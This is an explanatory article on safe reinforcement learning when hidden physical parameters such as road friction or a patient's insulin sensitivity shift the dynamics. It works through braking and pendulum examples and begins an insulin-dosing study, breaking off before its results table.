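# Safe reinforcement learning when hidden physical parameters change the dynamics

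## Hidden parameters, safety constraints and unseen shifts

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of controllers that learn by trial and error and must keep some kind of harm within a limit. For example, a warehouse robot should reach its shelf without hitting people, and an insulin-dosing program should keep a patient's blood glucose out of the dangerous range. Most methods learn in a single environment, usually a simulator, and enforce the limit there. The real system may differ from the simulator in a hidden parameter, which is a quantity the controller cannot observe, such as the friction of a floor, the mass of a load or a patient's sensitivity to insulin. A controller can then respect its limit at the end of training but break it on the first day of use, even though the training run had no bug and the task is the same.

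### Reinforcement learning with a constraint

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the controller) interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it observes a state $s$, such as the position and speed of a cart, and picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ and returns a number, the reward, which is high when the task is going well. The dynamics, or transition function, $T(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the next state or the probabilities of the possible next states. The agent chooses actions using its policy, $\pi$. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights to collect more reward. States, actions, reward and dynamics form a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

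Reward alone is an awkward way to express safety. A designer can subtract points for collisions, but then has to guess how many points a collision is worth, and a policy may earn enough elsewhere to make up the loss. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two things apart. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it as an MDP with one or more extra signals, called costs, and a limit $d$ on each. With a single cost $C$ the problem is

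$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. If the cost is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 on any other, $J_C$ is a discounted count of unsafe steps. The plain share of steps that are unsafe is the cost rate, which is easier to read and which many experiments report.

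*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the expectation in $J_C$ over the starting state, the policy's choices and the transition function $T$. $J_C$ can therefore change when $T$ changes, even if the policy's weights stay the same.

### How the standard algorithms pursue the limit

Lagrangian methods put a price on cost. They replace the constrained problem with a single score,

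$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and learn the price $\lambda$ along with the policy. One round of training runs the current policy, measures its reward and cost, and moves the weights toward more reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Then the price itself moves, up in proportion to the excess if the measured cost was above $d$, down (but never below zero) if it was under. Say the limit is 25 per episode, the policy incurs 40, and the step size for the price is 0.01. The price goes up by 0.15, and it keeps going up every round until the cost drops below 25. PPO-Lagrangian, or PPO-Lag, attaches this price to proximal policy optimization, a widely used learning algorithm that keeps each update of the policy small. Reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO) also penalizes the reward by the cost.

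The Lagrange multiplier always lags behind the current constraint violation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that it accumulates past violations, a form of integral control, which is known to overshoot. In one of their training runs, the constraint cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout, a quarter of a cycle apart. They damped the oscillations by making the multiplier also respond to the current size of the violation and to its trend. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the instability as a broadly recognized problem, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller that includes both the classic update rule and that of Stooke and colleagues as special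 cases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting.

All that work concerns safety during training. When physical parameters are hidden, it matters more that the penalty on cost exists only during training. The deployed policy has fixed weights that balanced reward and cost under the training physics, and no mechanism remains to raise the penalty if the cost goes up.

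Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, does without a slowly adapting price. At each update it looks for a change of weights $\Delta\theta$ that solves a small approximate problem:

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^\top \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_{\text{old}}) + b^\top \Delta\theta \le d, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\, \Delta\theta \le \eta.$$

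Here $g$ and $b$ are the estimated slopes of reward and cost with respect to the weights. The last condition keeps the new policy within a "trust region" of size $\eta$ around the old one, where the linear estimates are still roughly right. If no step in the region satisfies the cost condition, CPO uses that update only to reduce the cost, as *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (2023) describes.

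CPO comes with a theorem about how badly one update can overshoot:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\eta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the old one's in expected future cost, at the state where they differ most. It's worth putting numbers in. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ the second term is about $1400\,\epsilon$. If the cost is at most 1 per step, $J_C$ cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is empty as soon as $\epsilon$ passes about 0.07. The theorem is useful as a statement of how the overshoot scales with the size of the update, and much less useful as a number. It also compares two policies under the same transition function, and contains no term for a change in $T$.

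CPO's added complexity does not clearly improve results in practice either. Stooke and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, in which simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better. Both CPO and Lagrangian algorithms remain standard baselines.

### Environments that differ in a hidden parameter

Studying a change in $T$ requires a description of the environments it could change to. Much later work builds on the description in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013). A hidden-parameter Markov decision process (HiP-MDP) is a family of MDPs with the same states, actions and reward, whose dynamics $T(s' \mid s, a, \phi)$ depend on a parameter $\phi$ that the agent does not observe. (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris write $\theta$; later papers often use $\phi$, which also avoids a clash with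 the weights.) In their examples, an agent swings bats of different weights and lengths, handles cups containing different amounts of liquid, or drives cars that handle differently. Each task begins with a fresh draw of $\phi$ from a distribution $P_\Phi$ over the possible values. The value stays fixed until the next task, and the agent can tell when a new task has begun.

Given $\phi$, each member of the family is an ordinary MDP. This strong assumption makes the problem manageable because one or a few unknowns account for all the differences between environments, and every transition gives the agent some information about them.

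A hidden parameter can change the dynamics without changing the best policy. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested one such case, the cart-pole task, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced upright. They varied the pole's mass and length, which both affect how it moves, so the same push in the same state leads to a different next state. But for every pole they tried, the best policy was to push the cart in the direction the pole was falling. When there are safety constraints, the right action usually does depend on the hidden parameter. For example, a car's stopping distance depends on the road, so how early it must brake to avoid a wall or a pedestrian does too.

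The constrained version adds a cost function to the family. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) define it with a cost between 0 and 1 per step and a policy that receives both the state and a summary of the dynamics computed from past transitions. The quantity of interest is then $J_C(\pi, \phi)$, the cost of policy $\pi$ at parameter value $\phi$.

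Sensor noise resembles a hidden parameter but needs different treatment. Noise leaves the agent unsure what state it is in, whereas an agent facing a hidden parameter may know its state exactly and still be unsure what its next action will do. For example, a better speedometer reduces sensor noise, but it won't show how slippery the road is until the car brakes.

The agent may also receive the parameter as an input. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) covers this case under contextual MDPs, where a "context" selects the environment and may or may not be visible to the agent. (The survey abbreviates contextual MDP as CMDP, but here CMDP always means constrained MDP.) A visible context is one more number in the observation. Researchers sometimes give the true $\phi$ to a baseline, called an "oracle", to see how well it performs when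 it doesn't have to infer the parameter.

Finally, the goal can change, as when a delivery robot gets a new address. This changes the reward but not the physics. In a HiP-MDP, the reward function is the same for every value of the hidden parameters, so a failure can't be due to a new task. Benchmarks rarely isolate the physics in this way. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 19 varied the dynamics, and only one of those varied nothing else. They attribute the scarcity to engineering effort, since it is easier to redraw or rearrange a simulated scene than to build a simulator with adjustable physics.

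Whether $\phi$ stays constant within an episode also matters. A bat's length is fixed during a swing, but brakes heat up and fuel tanks empty with use. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which studies agents working with unfamiliar partners, extends the HiP-MDP with a second transition function for the hidden parameter, so that it can change within an episode, and lets the parameter affect the reward. If the parameter is constant, the model reduces to an ordinary MDP.

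Drift matters most for estimation. In the 2013 method, the belief about the hidden parameters is a bell curve that each new transition can only narrow. This is correct if $\phi$ is fixed for the episode. If $\phi$ drifts, the curve keeps narrowing around an outdated value, and a safety check that relies on its width will allow too small a margin.

### What "unseen" can mean

Papers on this subject test policies on "unseen" dynamics, which can mean at least three things. Suppose training varied friction between 0.5 and 1 and held gravity at 1.

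- A test at friction 0.73 uses a new value inside the training range. The policy has probably met close neighbours of it. The usual name for this is interpolation.
- A test at friction 0.2 uses a value outside the range, which is extrapolation.
- A test at gravity 0.8 changes a parameter that never varied in training. Strictly this is extrapolation too, from a range one point wide, but it is a harsher test. The network has had no example of what a change in gravity does to the motion, and a method that infers parameters on the fly may well attribute the change to friction, the only thing it has ever seen vary.

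When several parameters vary, a test combination can be new even if each of its values appeared in training. Kirk and colleagues describe a training set in which friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity is fixed at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction is fixed at 1. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 is then a new combination. They call this case combinatorial interpolation. A statement that test values lay "inside the training range" is therefore incomplete unless it also covers the combinations.

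The danger of a shift depends on its direction as well as its distance from the training range. Less grip than in training makes it harder for a car to stop, while more grip is harmless, so a small shift below the training range can be more dangerous than a large shift above it. Tests also often mix kinds of shift. Kwon and colleagues trained with gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction between 0.3 and 1.7 and tested from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, which is extrapolation on all five, but they also added obstacles to the test scenes. Some of any loss of safety in those tests would come from the added obstacles rather than the changed physics.

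Such tests are normally zero-shot: the policy's weights do not change after training. A zero-shot policy can still adapt, because it may take the recent history as input and act differently under different physics with the same weights. The usual yardstick for reward is the generalization gap, meaning performance in training minus performance in testing. For safety the sign flips,

$$\text{gap} = J_C(\pi, \text{test}) - J_C(\pi, \text{training}),$$

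and Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the term safety generalization gap for what they saw in simulated diabetes care, where policies that met their constraints in training frequently broke them on new patients. The gap needs to be read next to the test cost itself. A policy that violates its constraint on 30% of steps everywhere has a gap of zero.

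### Four things "safe" can mean

Suppose a policy is equally likely to run on a dry floor or a wet one. It violates its constraint on 0% of steps on the dry floor and 20% of steps on the wet floor, and the designer has set a limit of 10%. The policy meets the limit on average across the two floors but exceeds it on the wet floor.

The policy satisfies the constraint on average, since the mean of 0% and 20% is 10%, exactly at the limit. On the wet floor, however, its violation rate is twice the limit. The average becomes less informative as the bad environment becomes rarer. If only one floor in ten is wet, a policy could violate the constraint on every step there and still average 10%.

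The table sets out four requirements that the literature uses, with $\rho(\pi,\phi)$ for the cost rate of policy $\pi$ at parameter value $\phi$.

| Requirement | Formula | Dry floor 0%, wet floor 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost averaged over parameters | $\mathbb{E}_{\phi}[\rho(\pi,\phi)] \le 10\%$ | Holds, just |
| Cost for each parameter value | $\rho(\pi,\phi) \le 10\%$ for every $\phi$ | Fails on the wet floor |
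| Bounded probability of violation | $P(\text{any violation in an episode}) \le \delta$ | Cost rates alone do not settle it |
| No violation at any step | $P(\text{violation at step } t) = 0$ for every $t$ | Fails on the wet floor |

An algorithm that trains on a mixture of environments and constrains the expected cost, as PPO-Lag and CPO ordinarily do, limits the average cost across those environments. Requiring the cost to stay within the limit at every parameter value is a different mathematical problem, because one policy, chosen in advance, has to work for all of them. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) formulates this problem as deciding whether some setting of the parameters under the designer's control meets the requirement for every permitted setting of the other parameters. Kwon and colleagues use both versions.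 Their cost objective averages over $\phi$, while their safety constraint limits the cost rate at a given $\phi$, and only the constraint would detect a policy that is unsafe on the wet floor.

A bound on the probability of violation applies to whole episodes. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines it as staying inside a safe set for the entire horizon with probability at least $1-\delta$, and notes that a constraint on a suitably chosen expected cost can imply this condition but is not equivalent to it. The same cost rate can give different probabilities of violation per episode because violations may cluster. If each step of a ten-step episode on the wet floor is unsafe with probability 20%, independently of the others, about 89% of episodes contain a violation. If instead one episode in five is unsafe at every step and the rest are safe throughout, the rate per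 step is the same but only 20% of episodes contain a violation.

An algorithm that can only handle expected cost can still enforce a bound on the probability of a violation, though crudely. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of unsafe states. Limiting the expected number therefore limits the probability, but the limit has to be very strict. To guarantee a violation in at most 5% of 1,000-step episodes, the algorithm would have to keep the expected number of unsafe states to 0.05 per episode, or 0.005% of steps.

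With hidden parameters, a probability bound is also ambiguous. "Safe with probability 95%" may mean that 95% of episodes are safe in each environment, or that every episode is safe in 95% of environments and unsafe in the rest. The difference matters a great deal to a user who stays in one environment, such as a patient, because under the second meaning every episode could be unsafe for them.

Even without a hidden parameter, an average can hide bad episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simple example. An agent can go left repeatedly, gaining one unit of reward and taking one unit of damage each time, or go right and stop. If the expected damage may be at most 5, the best policy of the kind the paper considers goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its damage averages 5 but exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes. If the damage must never exceed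 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, and earns the same average reward. The same pattern appears with neural networks. In *Saute RL* (2022), which compares several algorithms on a simulated car task, one Lagrangian variant had an average safety cost of only about 1 per episode, but its cost was zero at the 90th percentile and 39 at the 99th.

Requiring no violation at any step involves no averaging. It is also the hardest condition to meet when $\phi$ is unknown. At the start of an episode, the agent has no transitions from which to identify its environment, so its first actions must be safe in every environment it might be in.

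### Three tools

Methods for keeping safety violations low under new dynamics mostly combine a few techniques. One technique protects against all the possible dynamics in an "uncertainty set" and directly addresses the safety requirement for each parameter value.

Domain randomization trains an agent in many simulators with randomly drawn parameters. Kirk and colleagues describe the hope that a wide enough spread of simulated conditions will bring training closer to the real ones. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this with giving the agent the parameter values directly. A policy trained with domain randomization but without memory must use one strategy for all the parameter values it might face, and unless the designer changes the objective, its safety constraint applies to the average across those values.

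Online identification means estimating the current dynamics, or a compact description of them, from recent transitions during operation. The policy can then brake early on ice and late on dry asphalt, if it has gathered enough evidence to tell the two apart before it needs to brake.

A shield, or safety filter, checks the policy's proposed action at run time and replaces or discourages it if it looks unsafe. Adding one does not require retraining the policy. Many shields check an action by predicting what will happen next, and that prediction depends on $\phi$, as does the policy's own safety. A shield whose model has the wrong friction can therefore let an unsafe action through.

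## A car braking on a road of unknown friction

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a flat road toward a stationary obstacle. The controller measures the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle exactly, and the brakes respond at once. The only unknown is the friction coefficient $\mu$, which sets how much force the tyres can put on the road before they slide.

The largest possible braking force is $\mu m g$, where $m$ is the car's mass and $g$ is gravity. Dividing by mass gives a maximum deceleration of $\mu g$. Mass cancels, so in this model a loaded car stops in the same distance as an empty one. Under full braking from speed $v$ that distance is

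$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

At 20 m/s and $g = 9.81$ m/s², the stopping distance is 25.5 m for $\mu = 0.8$, 51.0 m for $\mu = 0.4$ and 68.0 m for $\mu = 0.3$. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 0.3 to 0.9 for wet roads alone. So even if a camera correctly labels a road "wet", the stopping distance could be anywhere from 22.7 to 68.0 m.

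Friction and gravity enter the formula only as a product. A simulated car with $\mu = 0.4$ and doubled gravity slows exactly as fast as one with $\mu = 0.8$ and normal gravity, so no amount of braking data from a flat road can distinguish the two. Both cars stop in 25.5 m, so the controller doesn't need to distinguish them there, and an estimator that mistakes a change in gravity for a change in friction does no harm. The same mistake would do harm on a hill. Down a 10% slope, the car with normal gravity needs 29.3 m to stop and the car with doubled gravity needs 34.1 m, because gravity also pulls the car forward and that pull doesn't depend on friction.

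### Why the trained policy brakes so late

Suppose each training episode draws $\mu$ uniformly between 0.5 and 0.9, and the designer limits the probability of a collision to 10%. To keep the arithmetic short, the policy decides only how far from the obstacle to start full braking. Driving faster increases the reward, so each metre the car travels before braking adds slightly to it.

A 10% limit on collisions lets the policy fail on the most slippery tenth of the training roads, those with $\mu$ below 0.54. Stopping on the rest takes up to 37.8 m. Braking earlier than that would give up reward and braking later would break the limit, so training pushes the policy to brake at 37.8 m. If the designer allows no collisions in training, the policy brakes at 40.8 m, the stopping distance for $\mu = 0.5$.

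| Friction | Stopping distance | Brakes at 37.8 m | Brakes at 40.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25.5 m | Stops | Stops |
| 0.52 | 39.2 m | Hits at 3.8 m/s | Stops |
| 0.4 | 51.0 m | Hits at 10.2 m/s | Hits at 8.9 m/s |
| 0.3 | 68.0 m | Hits at 13.3 m/s | Hits at 12.6 m/s |

The last two rows test friction values outside the training range. At $\mu = 0.3$ both policies collide every time. Protecting the whole training range instead of 90% of it moved the braking point by only 3 m, which barely helps on a road where the car needs 68.0 m to stop. The impacts are also faster than any in training, where the 37.8 m policy never hit the obstacle at more than 5.4 m/s.

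The general reason is that maximizing reward uses up the safety margin whenever reward and safety conflict. The price $\lambda$ from the Lagrangian methods makes this precise. At an optimum (under standard technical conditions),

$$\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big) = 0,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. If the policy leaves some of its allowance unused, the price is zero, and the limit is not what holds the policy back. If the price is positive, the cost sits exactly at the limit. With the cost at the limit under the training dynamics $T$, the cost under new dynamics $T'$ is

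$$J_C(\pi, T') = d + \big[J_C(\pi, T') - J_C(\pi, T)\big],$$

and any increase at all, however small, is a violation. If every road in the example lost just 0.05 of friction, the 37.8 m policy would collide in 22.5% of episodes instead of 10%. With $\mu$ uniform between 0.3 and 0.7 it would collide in 60%.

The margin measured in training is correct for roads with $\mu$ of at least 0.5, but it is no evidence about a road with $\mu = 0.3$. The result is a safety generalization gap, like the one Kwon, Lamp and Feng found in simulated patients.

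The argument depends on the reward conflicting with safety. If the reward favoured a smooth ride, the policy might brake at a gentle 2 m/s² from 100 m away. It would then stop on every road with $\mu$ above 0.204, including many it had never trained on, but the designer would have got that protection by luck. Real training also stops short of the exact optimum, so a learned policy can land a little to either side of the limit. But where speed or output competes with safety, a designer who wants a margin for new dynamics has to add it deliberately. SPiDR tightens the constraint where simulators disagree, and derives this margin from a bound on the real cost.

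### What gentle braking reveals about the road

With online identification, the controller could brake at 25.5 m on a dry road and at 68.0 m on snow, but $\mu$ is hard to estimate while driving.

If the controller asks for a deceleration $u$, the road delivers

$$a = \min(u,\; \mu g).$$

If the controller requests a deceleration of 2 m/s², the car slows at 2 m/s² on every road in the example, since even $\mu = 0.3$ allows 2.94 m/s². Braking this way for longer would still establish only that $\mu$ is at least 0.204. To determine the actual value, the controller has to request more deceleration than the road can provide.

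Real tyres provide slightly more information about friction. A braking wheel turns a little slower than the car is moving, and the size of this slip at a given force differs somewhat between surfaces. In *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, Ojala (2026) reviews attempts to estimate friction from slip and notes that the signal is noisy and does not always track the available grip. He writes that friction stays "weakly observable until the peak tire force has been reached", so an estimator may have to wait for useful data. In a steering test in *Estimation of Tire-Road Friction for Road Vehicles* (2019), the estimates from two algorithms stayed at their initial value of 0.5 for 12 seconds, until the front tyres were slipping enough to give a reliable fit. For the car in the example, an estimate of 0.5 on a road with $\mu = 0.3$ gives a predicted stopping distance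 of 40.8 m, when the actual distance is 68.0 m.

Ojala also compared estimators on a simulated drive with deliberately sharp braking and steering. Four standard filters, which update their friction estimate at every moment, had average errors of 0.26 to 0.29. Versions that ignored the data whenever slip was too small to distinguish from noise had errors of 0.10 to 0.14. Even an error of 0.10 matters here, because a controller that uses a friction value of 0.5 when the true value is 0.4 underestimates its stopping distance by 10 m. The filters that always updated were also overconfident. Their one-standard-deviation band should have contained the true friction about 68% of the time, but did so only 8% to 38% of the time. Ojala expects performance to degrade in ordinary driving, where tyres reach their limit less often.

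Control theorists have a general condition for when data suffice to learn a parameter. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, consider a measured output $y(t) = \theta^{*\top}\phi(t)$, in which known signals $\phi(t)$ multiply unknown parameters $\theta^*$. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length $T > 0$ and a level $\alpha > 0$ such that

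$$\int_t^{t+T} \phi(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)^\top d\tau \;\ge\; \alpha I \qquad \text{for every } t.$$

The condition requires every window of length $T$ to contain enough variation to provide information about every unknown parameter. It is necessary and sufficient for the estimates to converge to the true values. In the braking example, the only unknown is $\mu$. The signal that multiplies it is $g$ while the tyres are at their limit and zero otherwise, so the integral is $g^2$ times the number of seconds spent at the limit, which is zero for a car that only brakes gently.

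*Adaptive Control* (2024) has a similar case, in which a constant input cannot distinguish two models that settle at the same output. A varying input would distinguish them, just as hard braking distinguishes $\mu = 0.3$ from $\mu = 0.5$. However, no braking pattern on a flat road can separate the product $\mu g$ into $\mu$ and $g$.

Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that an adaptive controller can follow its target closely without persistent excitation, and so without ever learning the true parameters. The gently braking car, for example, follows its 2 m/s² command perfectly even though its controller has almost no information about $\mu$. But $\mu$ limits how hard the car can brake, so a record of perfect tracking below that limit does not help in an emergency.

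### Braking in order to learn

An action can therefore both control the car and produce information. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced dual control for this situation. The controller has a reason to probe with large inputs, because they reveal more about the system, but also a reason to be cautious, because they can go wrong when the system is poorly known.

*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) examines a two-step problem in which the controller doesn't know how strongly, or even in which direction, its input moves the system. In one version, its best estimate of this strength is zero, which implies that no input will have any effect. Four of the five approximate methods compared therefore used a first input of zero, which taught the controller nothing and led to an average cost of 24.10. The best first input was 1.67, which reduced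 the average cost to 17.60, almost entirely because of what the controller learned before the second step. In another version, where the estimate is not zero, the best first input is a cautious 1.63, well below the 2.53 that would be best if the estimate were exact.

A short test brake is a sensible way to probe the friction. Suppose the car is 68 m from the obstacle and the controller commands a deceleration of 5 m/s² for half a second. If $\mu = 0.3$, the car slows at only 2.94 m/s², which shows that the road is slippery. The controller keeps braking, and the car just manages to stop in time because the test already used all the available friction. If the car does slow at 5 m/s², then $\mu$ is at least 0.51. The car is now doing 17.5 m/s with 58.6 m to go and needs 30.6 m to stop, so it can release the brakes and roll for another 28 m. If the test starts early enough, its only drawback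 is some lost speed on good roads.

Training with $\mu$ between 0.5 and 0.9 does not reward a policy for running this test. The policy might learn to brake very hard for a moment to tell 0.5 from 0.9, since that would let it start braking later on roads with more grip. But any request up to 4.9 m/s² gives the same result on every training road, so it provides no information during training, even though a request at that level would immediately reveal $\mu = 0.3$. Giving the policy a memory of past transitions does not solve this by itself, because the policy also needs an incentive to produce informative ones.

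Sullivan and colleagues designed a probe that a driver would barely notice. Their controller pushes the tyres on one axle toward their maximum force and uses the other axle to cancel the effect, so the car still follows the driver's pedals. In simulation, an estimator relying on the driver's inputs tracked the friction currently in use but never narrowed its estimate of the maximum. With active probing, identifying the tyre model took about 0.5 s in one example, within a full cycle of about 2.5 s that included the handover from the driver and back. On snow, the estimate was 0.284, about 5% off. At 20 m/s, the car travels 10 m during identification and 50 m during the full cycle, so probing has to happen before an emergency, as the design intends. Probing can also be unavailable when it would be useful. At one point, after a change of surface, the driver's demand left too little spare tyre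 force, and at another the controller did not probe because doing so could have made the car unstable. The simulation covered only straight-line driving.

### When braking comes too late

Now suppose the obstacle becomes visible only at 45 m, for instance because of a bend. With $\mu = 0.3$, the highest speed from which the car can stop in 45 m is

$$v = \sqrt{2 \times 0.3 \times 9.81 \times 45} \approx 16.3 \text{ m/s}.$$

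Above that speed, no action is safe. A car doing 20 m/s that brakes fully the instant the obstacle appears still hits it at 11.6 m/s. To avoid the collision, it would have had to start braking 23 m earlier, before the obstacle appeared. A shield that checks only the next step intervenes too late. If a step lasts 0.1 s, the shield first predicts a collision when the car is about 2 m from the obstacle, and full braking slows the car by only 0.3 m/s per step.

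On the training roads, the car never had to slow down before it saw the obstacle. At $\mu = 0.5$ it can stop in time from any speed up to 21.0 m/s, so a car doing 20 m/s could always wait. Driving safely at $\mu = 0.3$ therefore requires slowing down with nothing in sight, which would only have lost reward in training.

A useful definition of safety must therefore exclude both states that are already violations and states from which a violation has become unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) separates the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule, from the smaller safe set, which accounts for what the controls can do. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the standard definitions. A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. It is controlled invariant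 if some allowed choice of actions keeps the system inside. A safe set is then a controlled-invariant set within the constraint set, and its states can be called recoverable. The largest such set is the viability kernel, which *Safe Value Functions* (2021) describes as the states from which the controller can avoid failure forever.

For the car, it takes two lines to find this set. Let $x$ be the distance to the obstacle, $a$ the deceleration, and

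$$h = 2\mu g x - v^2, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = -2v\,(\mu g - a) \le 0.$$

Full braking keeps $h$ constant, and anything gentler reduces it. If $h$ is zero or positive, the car can still stop in time. Once $h$ is negative, no action can make it nonnegative again (ignoring steering), and the car will collide. The recoverable set is therefore $h \ge 0$. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) states the general result that any action taking the system out of the viability kernel leads to failure in finite time.

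The boundary of this set depends on the hidden parameter. At 20 m/s and 45 m, $h$ is positive for $\mu = 0.5$ and negative for $\mu = 0.3$. A shield that checks recoverability correctly but assumes $\mu = 0.5$ would let the car continue until it was 40.8 m from the obstacle, then brake fully and hit it at 12.6 m/s if $\mu$ were actually 0.3. If $\mu$ is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.9, the controller has to keep the car in states that are recoverable for every value in that range. Less friction always makes the recoverable set smaller, so these are the states in the set for $\mu = 0.3$. With 45 m of visibility, the car would stay at or below 16.3 m/s until a test brake showed that $\mu$ was higher than 0.3.

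### A pendulum for which no single value is the worst

The car is unusually simple because lower friction is worse in every state. A less simple example is a pendulum with a 1 kg weight on a light 1 m rod, driven by a motor with a maximum torque of 4 N·m. The rod must not hit a peg that sticks out at the horizontal position. The hidden parameter is gravity, which may be anywhere from 5 to 9.81 m/s².

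Gravity helps to slow the weight as it swings up from the bottom. With the motor braking as hard as it can, the rod stops short of the peg if its speed at the bottom is below 5.67 rad/s when $g = 9.81$, or below 4.75 rad/s when $g = 5$. Near the top, gravity instead pulls a leaning rod down toward the peg. The motor can hold the rod at rest at a lean of up to 53° when $g = 5$, but only 24° when $g = 9.81$.

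A designer can always assume the lowest plausible friction for the car and lose only time. The pendulum has no equally safe assumption, because an estimate of gravity that is wrong in either direction can cause a collision. A controller that assumes $g = 9.81$ will allow 5.5 rad/s at the bottom, which is too fast if gravity is really 5. One that assumes $g = 5$ will accept a 50° lean at the top, from which the rod falls onto the peg if gravity is really 9.81. The controller therefore has to check each state against the value of gravity that is worst for that state.

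## Eight safe learning algorithms on patients they were not trained on

Insulin dosing resembles the pendulum more than the car, because a wrong guess in either direction does harm. Insulin lowers blood glucose by an amount that depends on the patient as well as the dose. A dose that suits one patient can push a more sensitive patient's glucose dangerously low and leave a less sensitive patient's too high. In their 2026 diabetes study, Kwon and colleagues treat insulin sensitivity, absorption and clearance as hidden parameters. They measure how eight standard safe learning algorithms perform when the patient changes, and how much a shield helps.

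### The virtual patients

The simulator is a set of differential equations for digestion, glucose, insulin and exercise. It is derived from the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for trials on virtual patients. Its patients are ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, weighing from 24 to 111 kg. Each appears in three settings: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Type 1 patients make no insulin, while type 2 patients make some but respond to it poorly.

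Every five minutes the policy recommends a bolus (a single dose of insulin) and an amount of carbohydrate to eat, either of which can be zero. A pump also delivers steady background insulin that the policy does not control. The policy receives 14 numbers, including a noisy glucose reading, its trend, the time of day, the time and size of the next scheduled meal, and the amount of insulin still active from earlier boluses. The simulator computes active insulin from a fixed decay curve, so the same boluses give the same number whether a patient clears insulin quickly or slowly. The policy is a small network without memory, so it has few ways to detect that it is treating a different patient.

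The simulator rejects a recommended bolus when the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL and a recommended meal when it is above 200. It also requires an hour between boluses and between meals, and allows at most eight boluses and seven meals a day. These rules apply to every policy, even the ones labelled "unshielded", so any failures in the results occurred despite a simple safety filter.

The reward rises when an action lowers the clinical risk forecast for the next two hours, compared with doing nothing, and falls slightly for needless intervention. The cost reflects how dangerous the patient's current glucose is, with more weight on low glucose. At a steady reading, the cost is 7.5 times as high at 10 mg/dL below the safe range as at 10 mg/dL above it. Actions that raise the reward therefore mostly improve safety too, unlike in the braking example. If safety still drops on new patients,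 doses learned to fit one body are a more likely cause than a conflict with the reward, which is probably not the main one.

For each age group and setting, each algorithm trained only on patient 1 of ten, with a cost limit of 100 per one-day episode. Training ran for 5 million steps, or about 17,000 simulated days. The finished policy then treated patients 2 to 10 for seven days at a time without further training (zero-shot). Every test therefore extrapolates from one patient's parameters, and many parameters change at once. Eight algorithms, three settings and three age groups make 72 combinations, and each ran with three random seeds. The eight algorithms are PPO-Lag, CPO, RCPO, TRPO-Lag (another Lagrangian method), and FOCOPS, PCPO, CRPO and CUP, which also try to keep expected cost under a limit during training.

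### How much safety the policies lost

Kwon and colleagues report clinical measures rather than the training cost. Time in range is the percentage of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises as glucose moves away from that value, faster when glucose falls than when it climbs. The index is about 7.7 at both 70 and 180 mg/dL, and it is the same at 54 as at 232. The table gives results without the shield, averaged over patients, age groups and settings.

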